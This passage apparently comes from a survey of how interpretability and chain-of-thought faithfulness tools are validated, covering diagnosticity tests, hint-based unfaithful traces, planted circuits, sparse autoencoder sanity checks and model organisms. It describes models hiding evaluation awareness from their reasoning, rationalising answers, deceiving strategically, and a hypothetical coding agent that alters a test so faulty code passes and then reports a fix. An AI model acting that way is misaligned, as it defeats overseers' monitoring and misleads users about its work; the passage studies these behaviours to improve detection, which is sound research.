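| Inverted metric | 7 | 3 | 90 | 0.07 | 0.085 |

If ties count as failures, a metric that can hardly tell explanations apart gets the same score as one that reliably ranks them backwards. Zaman and Srivastava used that rule in an early preprint of *A Causal Lens*, and simulatability scored between 0.005 and 0.077. The published version counts a tie as half a success, and simulatability scores between 0.499 and 0.512. Simulatability didn't rank explanations backwards under either rule. A score of 0.5 is still ambiguous, because a metric that always ties and one that picks at random both get it. Researchers should therefore also report the share of ties.

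### Same answer, different reasons

Random numbers can serve as a bad list of importance ratings, but random text isn't an explanation at all. Zaman and Srivastava therefore developed *Causal Diagnosticity*, which they published at the EMNLP conference in 2025. It gives two versions of a model different reasons for the same answer. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", it works like this:

1. Edit one version of the model so that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other so that she is a lawyer. Both versions should now answer "No".
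2. Write an explanation to match each edit: "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "No, Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer".
3. Give both explanations to the researcher version and score each of them with the metric under test.
4. Count a success if the researcher explanation scores higher, and half a success for a tie.

The lawyer explanation is fluent, relevant and leads to the same answer, but it is unfaithful because this version of the model has no such fact about Rihanna. In the lawyer version, the labels would be reversed.

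Suppose the metric is filler tokens, which replaces the explanation with dots and records how far the probability of the answer falls. Suppose also that the researcher version gives "No" a probability of 0.95 after the researcher explanation, 0.85 after the lawyer explanation and 0.60 after the dots. The researcher explanation then scores 0.35 and the lawyer explanation 0.25, so the metric ranks this pair correctly.

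Zaman and Srivastava built four tasks on this plan:

| Task | Example question | One version's reason | The other version's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple and grape are | Dog and grape are |
| Multi-hop | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood? | Baldwin has 4, Eastwood 7 | Baldwin has 3, Eastwood 7 |
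| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to what? | Both are capitals | Both are cities in those countries |

In the Analogy task, one version has a different city, such as Lyon, as the capital of France, but still has Paris as a French city. Both versions can reach the answer "France", but only the other version can do so through the fact that Paris is the capital.

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made these edits by putting the new fact in the prompt, before the question, and left the model's weights unchanged, so the "two models" are one model with two prompts. They also supplied the explanations, because an explanation written by the model might not mention the edited fact.

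### Which metrics passed

They tested two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. These are the published diagnosticity scores, with Qwen's first in each cell:

| Metric | FactCheck | Object counting | Multi-hop | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.534 / 0.859 |
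| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.590 / 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.318 / 0.939 |
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.501 / 0.501 |

Filler tokens was the only metric that scored significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. On the multi-hop task, no other metric did so with either model. Measuring the change in probability, rather than only whether the answer changed, made a large difference. With Qwen on FactCheck, the yes-or-no version of filler tokens scored 0.500.

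The preprint had instead concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat guessing. On FactCheck with Gemma, filler tokens scored 0.280 in the preprint and 0.893 in the published version. The treatment of ties can't explain a change that large in a continuous score. A more likely cause is whether the score keeps the sign of the change in probability. In one object-counting question, replacing a correct explanation with dots raised the model's probability for its answer from 0.85 to 0.95. The published version gives that explanation a negative score, but taking the absolute value would make it positive. Zaman and Srivastava note that this choice significantly affects the results. They are right to keep the sign, but it is uncomfortable that such a small decision can move a metric from well below chance to the top of the table.

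The test also works only for metrics that can score an explanation supplied to them. It can't be used on counterfactual edits, because they change the question and need the model to write a new explanation.

### Did the edits take hold?

The labels would be meaningless if the researcher version of the model did not use its new fact. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether it did using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a model. If an edit worked, the explanation that matches it should have lower perplexity than the other explanation.

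On FactCheck it did in nearly all pairs, and the edits for multi-hop reasoning and object counting came next. On Analogy it did in fewer than half. They suggest this is likely because the edits contradicted widely known facts about capital cities, and they call the Analogy results unreliable. CC-SHAP has both the highest score in the table (0.939) and the lowest (0.318) on that task, so neither score is good evidence about the metric.

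The check is only a proxy for whether the model relies on a fact. "The capital of France is Paris" is a common sentence, so it could have low perplexity even in a model that had stopped relying on it. A successful edit shows that the model has a fact available, but doesn't show that the fact produced its answer. In the chain-of-thought tests, the model also reads the explanation before it answers. If the researcher version answers "No" because it read "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer", then the explanation labelled unfaithful helped produce the answer.

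### What filler tokens may be detecting

Zaman and Srivastava also tried a simpler form of filler tokens, which replaces the whole explanation with three dots. It did better still on FactCheck, with 0.948 for Qwen and 0.928 for Gemma. But the model's input is then the same whichever explanation the dots replace, so the probability after replacement is also the same and cancels out when the two explanations are compared. In the Rihanna example, the metric gives the higher score to the explanation that leaves the model more confident of "No".

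The prompt in that example states that Rihanna is a researcher, and the lawyer explanation contradicts it. A contradiction would plausibly make the model less confident. A metric could therefore do very well on these pairs by responding to conflicts with the prompt, but miss a rationalisation that is consistent with the prompt.

Two further experiments with Qwen give some reason to worry about this. One used MEMIT, an editing method that changes the model's weights and leaves the prompt alone:

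| Filler tokens, Qwen | Fact in the prompt | Fact in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | 0.828 | 0.498 |
| Object counting | 0.630 | 0.496 |
| Analogy | 0.561 | 0.768 |

Far fewer of the MEMIT edits succeeded on FactCheck, which could explain the fall in score there. On object counting, though, more of them succeeded and the filler tokens score still fell to chance. On Analogy, better edits came with a better score. Zaman and Srivastava compared the two editing methods across all the metrics, found no significant difference outside FactCheck, and concluded that the choice of method doesn't substantially affect the overall results. That may be true on average, but the leading metric's scores changed a lot.

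In the other experiment, Qwen wrote the explanations itself. The average for filler tokens over the four tasks fell from about 0.68 to 0.50, and paraphrasing did best. Again, the differences between the two kinds of explanation were not significant overall. On two of the tasks, Qwen's explanations often failed to reflect the edits, so some of the labels may be wrong. Researchers therefore have to choose between artificial explanations with fairly secure labels and natural ones with doubtful labels.

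The scores also vary from one model to another. With the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, filler tokens scored 0.578 on FactCheck instead of 0.828, and tests on models up to ten times larger showed no consistent trend. A high diagnosticity score is good evidence that a metric can separate one sort of pair in one model, but it doesn't show that the metric works in general.

### Traces made by instruction

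A one-sentence explanation about Rihanna is also very different from several paragraphs of reasoning by a model that has already chosen its answer. Angdembay and colleagues used two methods to make models write whole traces of that kind, then checked whether the traces from either method resembled those the experts had labelled unfaithful in FaithCoT-Bench.

The simpler way to produce an unfaithful explanation is to ask for a rationalisation. Researchers had a model solve a set of mathematics problems step by step, and kept each trace as genuine if its answer was correct. They also gave the same model the correct answers and asked for "clear, convincing" reasoning that led to them. Both kinds of trace cover the same problems and reach the same correct answers, so a classifier can't separate them by topic or correctness.

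To see whether the difference shows up inside the model, they removed the instruction, fed the question and the trace back in, and trained a probe on the activations at the end. The probes did significantly better than chance in all seven open models they tested, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81 on unseen traces. A classifier that used only surface features of the writing stayed near chance for five of the seven.

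This looks like an excellent test set, but the instructed traces may not be unfaithful, because a model that is told the answer can still work the problem out. It may well do so for an easy algebra problem it can solve, and then its trace describes what it did.

### Traces made with a hint

Angdembay and colleagues used the other, less tidy method. They first asked each problem without a hint and kept the correct solutions as genuine traces. When the model got a problem wrong, they asked again with a hint that always named the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure". If the model switched to that answer and its reasoning never referred to the hint, they put the trace in the unfaithful set. They collected 185 of these hint-flip traces from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen2.5-7B.

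The label records that the model's answer was wrong without the hint and matched the hint when one was given. This doesn't prove that the hint made the difference, because both models chose their words partly at random and an answer could also change by luck. When Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama its problems once more without a hint, it solved 59% of them. It failed two further attempts at only 47 of the 185 problems. Some of the supposedly unfaithful traces may therefore be ordinary solutions that happened to come on the run with the hint.

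Even when a hint does change the answer, silence about it doesn't settle the matter. In their paper on hints, Zaman and Srivastava separate two routes by which a hint can act. Call the original question $x$, the reasoning the model wrote for it $c$, and the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint $c_h$. The *indirect effect* is the change in the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer when the model gets the original question, with no hint, but reads the reasoning from the hinted run:

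$$\text{indirect effect}=p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c).$$

If the hinted answer has a probability of 0.05 with the original reasoning and 0.35 with the reasoning written with the hint, the indirect effect is 0.30. The hint isn't in the prompt in either case, so the difference must come from the written reasoning. The *direct effect* is the change in probability when researchers add the hint to the prompt but keep the original reasoning.

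Zaman and Srivastava found that hints attributed to a Stanford professor had an indirect effect on the answer, through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This held in all three small models and on all three datasets they tested, and the indirect effect was often about as large as the direct effect. In these cases the trace leaves out one cause of the answer, but the steps it contains help to produce that answer.

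It can also be hard to confirm that a trace doesn't mention a hint. Zaman and Srivastava's LLM judge mostly agreed with their annotations but found only 31% of the mentions. They repeated their comparisons on traces that contained no hint words, and their findings held. Angdembay and colleagues used word patterns from the start and scanned the traces again for leaks.

### Do constructed traces resemble the annotated ones?

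Angdembay and colleagues trained probes on each constructed set and applied them to the traces that experts had labelled. If a constructed set captures the same property, a probe that learned from it should give higher scores to the traces the experts called unfaithful. They tested traces with wrong answers and traces with right answers separately, so that a probe couldn't succeed by detecting mistakes. These are the AUROCs for probes trained on mathematics problems, averaged over all the layers of the network:

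| Probe trained on | Llama, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Qwen, wrong answers | Qwen, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed traces | 0.431 | 0.557 | – | 0.517 |
| Hint-flip traces | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.484 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 result is significantly better than chance (p = 0.017, or 0.034 after correcting for the two planned tests). The probe trained on instructed traces did no better than chance on the same Llama traces. Qwen's probes didn't carry over from the mathematics problems at all.

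Llama's result may have reflected question difficulty, because the genuine traces came from problems the model had solved at the first attempt and the hint-flip traces from problems it had failed. To check, Angdembay and colleagues trained another probe on the activations for the question alone. Its AUROC was 0.646 within the hint set, so difficulty explains part of the hint-flip probe's success there. But the question probe didn't carry over to the annotated traces, where it scored 0.413, and neither did a classifier trained on the text of the traces, which scored 0.476. The hint-flip probe therefore seems to have learned something from the reasoning that isn't in the question or the measured features of the text.

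It is unclear what the probe learned. Every hint-flip trace ends in a right answer, yet the probe transferred to annotated traces with wrong answers and showed no detectable transfer to those with right answers. The hint-flip traces and the annotated traces with wrong answers may both contain written steps that differ from how the model would have reached an answer on its own. This is true of at least some hint-flip traces, but it is a guess for the annotated ones.

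The two constructed sets resembled each other more than either resembled the experts' cases. For each set, Angdembay and colleagues computed a direction in activation space, the difference between the average activations of unfaithful and faithful traces. In Llama, the directions for the two constructed sets had a cosine similarity of 0.63, but their similarities to the direction for the annotated wrong-answer traces were −0.32 for the instructed set and −0.11 for the hint set. Probes trained on one constructed set also scored above chance on the other, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.63. A researcher who validated a detector on both constructed sets and took the agreement as confirmation would therefore have been misled.

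In Llama, the instructed traces were the cleanest construction, with matched problems, matched answers and few surface clues, but also the least representative. A probe could separate them easily, yet what it learned didn't apply to the cases the experts had labelled. Angdembay and colleagues recommend testing any constructed set against annotated cases before using it in their place, and publishing the question-only and surface-feature results beside the probe's own.

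This advice is sensible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from two small models and one benchmark, with 144 annotated wrong-answer traces for Llama and 126 for Qwen. Only 26 of Llama's right-answer traces are unfaithful, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The AUROC of 0.616 is also weak. When Angdembay and colleagues kept only the 47 problems that Llama had repeatedly failed, the AUROC was similar (0.596) but no longer significant (p = 0.078).

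The result also depends on where the hint-flip traces come from. When they came from logic questions instead of mathematics, Llama's probes no longer carried over to the annotated wrong-answer traces, while Qwen's now did, reaching 0.553 (p = 0.046). That test was exploratory and one of three, and its result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

A probe could also fail to transfer because of errors in the annotations. The experts judged only the text, so a probe that correctly detected a rationalisation with no visible signs would be marked wrong. The comparison shows which constructed set is closer to the experts' labels, but that set may not be the one closer to actual unfaithfulness.

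Research on lying shows a similar pattern. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares cases where a model is told to deceive in its prompt with cases where it deceives unprompted. Probes trained and tested on instructed deception scored a perfect 1.000, and probes trained on spontaneous deception did almost as well on the same test. On spontaneous deception, probes trained on instructed examples did worse than those trained on spontaneous ones. When the task was to identify the type of deception, training on instructed examples gave results no better than chance on spontaneous ones.

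## Can a known mechanism be planted in the model?

Constructed explanations can be mislabeled because researchers control the text but not the computation behind it. If they build or train the network themselves, they may know what it computes before applying any metric. They can then check whether a tool finds a mechanism they planted, and whether it reports one where none exists.

### Networks that run a known program

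*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program determines the weights, so a researcher knows which components perform the computation. But the compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of the weights and activations are zero, and that a tool tuned on such networks might not suit trained ones.

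Gupta and colleagues therefore *trained* transformers to run known programs. Suppose a program counts the letter "a" in a word and reports whether the count is odd or even. "Salad" has two and "banana" has three. If we run the program on "salad" but paste in the count from "banana", it reports "odd". Their method assigns one component of the transformer to the count, copies that component's activations from the "banana" run into the "salad" run, and trains the network until it also answers "odd". It also swaps the activations of components with no assigned role, and trains the network until those swaps don't change its answer. Without this second condition, the unassigned components ended up performing part of the computation.

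The benchmark has 86 small transformers, and the 16 that Gupta and colleagues used in their main tests passed both conditions on all the validation data. When they replaced activations with average values, only the assigned components affected the output. When they used zeros, however, other components did too. They concede that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

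ACDC beat subnetwork probing on InterpBench (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two circuit-finding tools had looked about equally good on circuits found by hand. ACDC intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, while subnetwork probing relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network. Gradients were very small in the InterpBench networks, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain subnetwork probing's weaker result. If so, part of ACDC's lead comes from how they built the benchmark.

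*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) extends InterpBench with more pairs of models and tasks, so that researchers can train a circuit finder on some networks and test it on others. It also states that no established method yields a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can also apply a tool to a network that has learned nothing. This is a useful check on automated explanation scores, which measure how well a verbal label fits a neuron or feature. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini describes the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. It then uses only that description to sort 20 new texts, half of which activate the neuron. Guessing scores 0.5. In a transformer that allows only a few neurons to be active at once, 100 randomly chosen neurons averaged 0.866. An ordinary transformer of the same width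 scored 0.667, and a narrower one scored 0.565.

For ordinary models, researchers often score the features of a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary,

$$\mathbf{x}\approx\sum_j z_j\mathbf{d}_j,$$

where most of the $z_j$ are zero. Each direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a candidate feature, and $z_j$ is how active it is.

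In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings the trained and random models had similar scores, and for the largest model their ROC curves overlapped. The gap between trained and random models was wider at the smallest sizes.

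One feature from the random networks responded to the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, simulation equipment or running shoes. Even an untrained network represents a given word fairly consistently, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it, and a description that mentions the word will predict when the feature is active. This helps explain the high scores, which accurately measure prediction but aren't evidence that the network learned a concept. When Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

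They also found that the number of different tokens that activate a feature did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random models most features still responded to only one or a few.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised part of the autoencoder. They fixed either the dictionary directions or the weights that decide when each feature is active, or let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These versions did nearly as well as fully trained ones:

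| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding single features that match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Training can still change a partly random direction considerably. Under the distance limit, a direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. The versions with fully fixed parts are the cleaner test, and Korznikov and colleagues found those competitive too.

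They also built artificial activations from known directions, so they could check how many of the directions an autoencoder recovered. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 of 3,200 directions. When some directions appeared much more often than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most frequent ones, while the fourth recovered 43%. This difference did not show up in their reconstruction scores.

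*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the concern to other methods. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. Probes and even causal analyses can likewise yield plausible explanations of random neural networks. The paper recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative, such as "this network has learned nothing".

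For probes, a similar control is to shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" at random and repeat the whole analysis. The probe may still fit its training examples perfectly, but its AUROC on new examples should average 0.5. The repeated analysis has to include every choice the researcher made, such as which layer to report. With 50 new examples of each kind, chance gives the AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the best of 40 independent layers would score about 0.62 on average with shuffled labels. Neighbouring layers in a real model are similar, so the actual figure would be lower, and the researcher can estimate it from the shuffled runs.

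### One trait, many ways to train it

These controls reveal false alarms, but a tool that never reported anything would pass them all. Researchers find out what a tool misses by testing it on *model organisms*, which are models they have trained to have a known trait.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave each small language model one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They taught each quirk in seven ways. Some models learned from sample conversations, some from documents that described the quirk indirectly, and some from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They used each of these three methods with and without unrelated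 training data. The seventh, more realistic way was to work the quirk into the preference data that the model's developers had used in its original training.

A quirk that shows up more often is easier to find, so they adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared at similar rates. They then tried several tools, including *activation oracles*, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles received activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that hadn't been told the quirk guessed it from the oracle's answers, and an LLM judge that had been told the quirk graded the guess.

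The 61 organisms included versions of the quirks in two different base models. Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 "students", which learned a quirk only by imitating the replies of a model that already had it. One was incoherent, so they left it out. These are the average rates at which the oracles revealed the quirk:

| How the model acquired the quirk | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
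| Direct training, quirk worked into the original DPO data | 10.8% |
| Imitation, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Imitation of a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitation of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitation of a teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Two developers testing the same oracle could therefore report very different results if they used different kinds of organism. No simple rule predicts the difference. Adding unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder for oracles to detect in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, with little difference in the other four. The ranking of training methods also changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between the two base models. Changing the order of the training data had a much smaller effect, so the differences are probably not just noise.

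Visibility here is a score from an LLM judge, and another judge measured how often each quirk appeared. Szablewski and colleagues checked for false credit by applying the judge for one quirk to models with a different quirk, and the oracles' scores were very low. Random grading mistakes would also tend to shrink the gap between 41.1% and 16.3% rather than create it. The grading could still distort the gap if, for example, guesses about students were vaguer and the judge was strict about vague guesses.

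### A marker for a hidden state

A preference for Italian food is always present in the model, but some states depend on the prompt. One is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises a prompt as a test. Developers usually measure it by having an LLM judge look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that this method can miss awareness the model doesn't mention. When the UK AI Security Institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet the rate of mentioning an evaluation unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

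Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test. They first trained it on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that behave this way. They then trained it to keep both the symbol and any talk of testing out of its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol labels each prompt, so researchers can check whether a tool that reads the earlier activations predicts it correctly.

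They first checked what the symbol meant. On harmful requests from one benchmark, the model used it 5% of the time, rising to 94.3% when told it was being evaluated and falling to zero when told it wasn't. This is good evidence that the symbol is linked to the idea of evaluation. But without such a statement, its use mostly tracked exam-like formats. Across prompts, it had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the original model's remarks that a question looked like a test question, but −0.09 with remarks that someone seemed to be testing its behaviour. As a label, the symbol therefore covers the first kind of evaluation awareness much better than the second.

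The tools included ten probes. Donnelly and colleagues built four from prompts that stated the setting, and trained the other six on the original model's reasoning, which an LLM judge had labelled. They also used the judge's labels for the original model to choose each probe's layer. They tested the probes on the new model's symbol only after making these choices. Mistakes by the judge could have made a probe worse, but could not have made the final test easier.

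They compared the probes with activation oracles and with the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words an activation would make the model more likely to produce. These are the AUROCs for the best version of each tool, just before the model begins its reasoning:

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user chats (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
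| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| Evaluation-awareness tests (EvalAwareBench) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Evaluation-awareness tests (Triggers) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The best probe and the lens worked fairly well on ordinary chats, the oracle did best on EvalAwareBench, and no method worked on Triggers. The four probes built from stated settings had medians of only 0.45 to 0.56. Even the best medians overstate performance, because they come from the best of many versions and positions. The BBH results are suspect because every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.527 for the probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

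One of the failed probes had an AUROC of 0.443 on Triggers, no better than chance. But when Donnelly and colleagues added the probe's direction to the model's activations, the symbol appeared in 45.7% of answers instead of 4.8%, and when they subtracted it, the symbol disappeared. So even if adding a direction changes a model's behaviour, a probe that reads that direction may not detect when the behaviour occurs naturally.

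### Labels that depend on beliefs

Whether an example should be labelled deceptive depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers don't yet have the confidently labelled examples needed to test a detector for it.

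A simple habit can look like a strategy. Suppose researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model may just be responding to the name, without aiming to mislead her. The training makes its answers false, but calling them deceptive also requires a claim about why the model gives them. To support that claim, researchers would have to vary the situation, for instance by making Alice suspicious, and see whether the model adapts.

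Another problem is that a model may be role-playing rather than trying to deceive. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. The benchmark would label the reply dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving a real president.

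A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim under normal conditions. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere. A lie detector that did not flag the reply would be right, but a researcher who had labelled the reply a lie would count that as a miss.

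Smith and colleagues had hoped that model organisms would avoid these problems. Researchers can train a model on documents that assert a false fact, but they still have to check whether the model believes it, using much the same methods as for an ordinary model. If they also train it to hide the belief, they can't check by asking. A belief is easier to confirm if it affects other behaviour. For example, a model that secretly believes its user is a woman may give different advice as a result. Donnelly and colleagues' symbol works similarly.

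Another option is to label a case as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, but point out that all unstated deception is then counted as honesty. A detector could score well by picking up words about deceiving, and no one would know whether it worked on a model that does not state its intentions.

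### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team now gives this kind of unstated reasoning high priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that the team had shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work with nearer-term benefits, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

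*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In principle, the models could develop a private code in which a sentence about cooking helps rebuild an activation that has nothing to do with cooking.

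Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. They measured whether the descriptions revealed facts that the model could infer from a conversation, such as the user's occupation, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training. They compared individual findings with results from other interpretability methods and with the effects of changing the prompt. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those agents did better than agents without the tool.

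The last test is the closest to practical use, but it mainly shows that the descriptions contain good leads, since an agent can succeed with a partly false description by following up the true part. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer. It also reports that the descriptions indicated that the model recognised an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark. Nobody knows the correct percentage, so an organism with a marker would make a useful test.

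Donnelly and colleagues' oracle result shows why such a test needs a control. The oracle is a language model with extra training in reading activations. When they removed that training and asked the same questions, the best median AUROC was 0.580, compared with 0.632 for the trained oracle. Chance is 0.5, so most of the oracle's modest success didn't depend on that training.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the Jacobian lens, a word-based readout, that discards noisy data and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. They describe the work as preliminary, and it appeared too late to be included in the comparisons above.

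### Are planted mechanisms like natural ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted mechanism may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning makes a quirk easy to find partly because the training data are stylistically unnatural. A tool could therefore succeed by detecting traces of fine-tuning that a naturally acquired trait would not leave. Compiled programs are limited to mechanisms that people think to write. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, by using Fourier transforms. Researchers understood this method only after the model had learned it, so they probably would not have thought to plant it.

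Gupta and colleagues reply that their small networks are a minimum test, because a tool that can't find the right circuit there won't find it in a large language model. This would follow if the planted circuits were easier to find in every way that matters to the tool. Their own explanation for the gradient-based results suggests the circuits aren't, since a tool could fail because of unusually small gradients and still work on an ordinary network. Donnelly and colleagues also call their setting easy, because their model relies on conspicuous cues. But they built their tools on the original model and tested them on one whose later training may have changed how it represents evaluation. Failing such a test is a strong reason to doubt a tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool is useless elsewhere.

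Szablewski and colleagues respond by testing each tool on many model organisms, including students of DPO-trained teachers. This is the best available reply, because a tool that works across many training methods is less likely to depend on a flaw in one of them. Natural traits could still fall outside the range these organisms cover. All the organisms acquired their quirks late in training, and the researchers expect traits acquired earlier to be harder to detect.

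The objection applies less to negative controls. If a tool reports a hidden goal in a network with random weights, the report is false, however unnatural the network is.

Natural cases will eventually be necessary, and Smith and colleagues suggest looking for them in models that take actions as well as talk. A coding agent might change a test so that its faulty program passes, then tell the user it has fixed the program. The record of its edits would show that the statement was false, but not whether the agent meant to mislead the user or had simply learned that such statements earn approval.

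## How can a metric be statistically significant and point the wrong way?

A negative control shows whether a metric gives a false alarm when there is nothing to find, but not whether its scores go up when they should go down. An ordinary significance test doesn't show this either, because consistently reversed scores are as significant as consistently correct ones. The best-documented example of a reversal is the step-removal score, which averages how far the probability of a model's answer moves when researchers delete each step of its trace in turn.

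### The inversion of step removal

Angdembay and colleagues compared the score with the experts' labels on 633 FaithCoT-Bench traces from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the two models for which the benchmark stores step-removal scores. The AUROC was 0.349 (95% interval 0.305 to 0.389). If the score were unrelated to the labels and the traces were independent, a result this far from 0.5 would occur less than once in a billion samples. Traces from the same model and subject may resemble each other, but allowing for that widens the interval to 0.272 to 0.425, which is still below 0.5.

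An AUROC below 0.5 can come from a clerical error, such as saving the scores in reverse. The release doesn't include the code that produced the scores, so the researchers wrote their own version from the description and ran it on 30 traces. Its scores correlated 0.71 with the stored ones, which means the stored scores had not simply been reversed.

The averages show where the inversion comes from:

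| Answer | Experts' label | Traces | Mean step-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Faithful | 289 | 0.230 |
| Correct | Unfaithful | 74 | 0.405 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 123 | 0.371 |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | 147 | 0.397 |

Faithful traces with correct answers have a far lower average than the other three groups, whose averages are similar. The metric is inverted when the model is right, with an AUROC of 0.333 (0.264 to 0.408). When the model is wrong, the AUROC is 0.470 (0.402 to 0.538), so the metric has no detectable relation to the labels.

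### Why a solved problem gets a low score

In the television example, the model that could redo a deleted step got a low score and the model that guessed first got a high one. Angdembay and colleagues offer this explanation for the inversion. As another example, suppose a jacket costs $60 after a 25% discount, and the question asks for the original price: A $75, B $80, C $85 or D $90. One model works out the answer, while another picks B first and then writes reasons for it. The probabilities in the two example traces below are invented, and chosen so that the scores match the two averages for correct answers.

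| | Solved the problem | Chose B first |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The discount leaves 75% of the price | The price must be well above $60, so A is too low |
| Step 2 | So 0.75 × price = 60 | C and D are too high for a 25% discount |
| Step 3 | 60 / 0.75 = 80, which is B | Only B is left |
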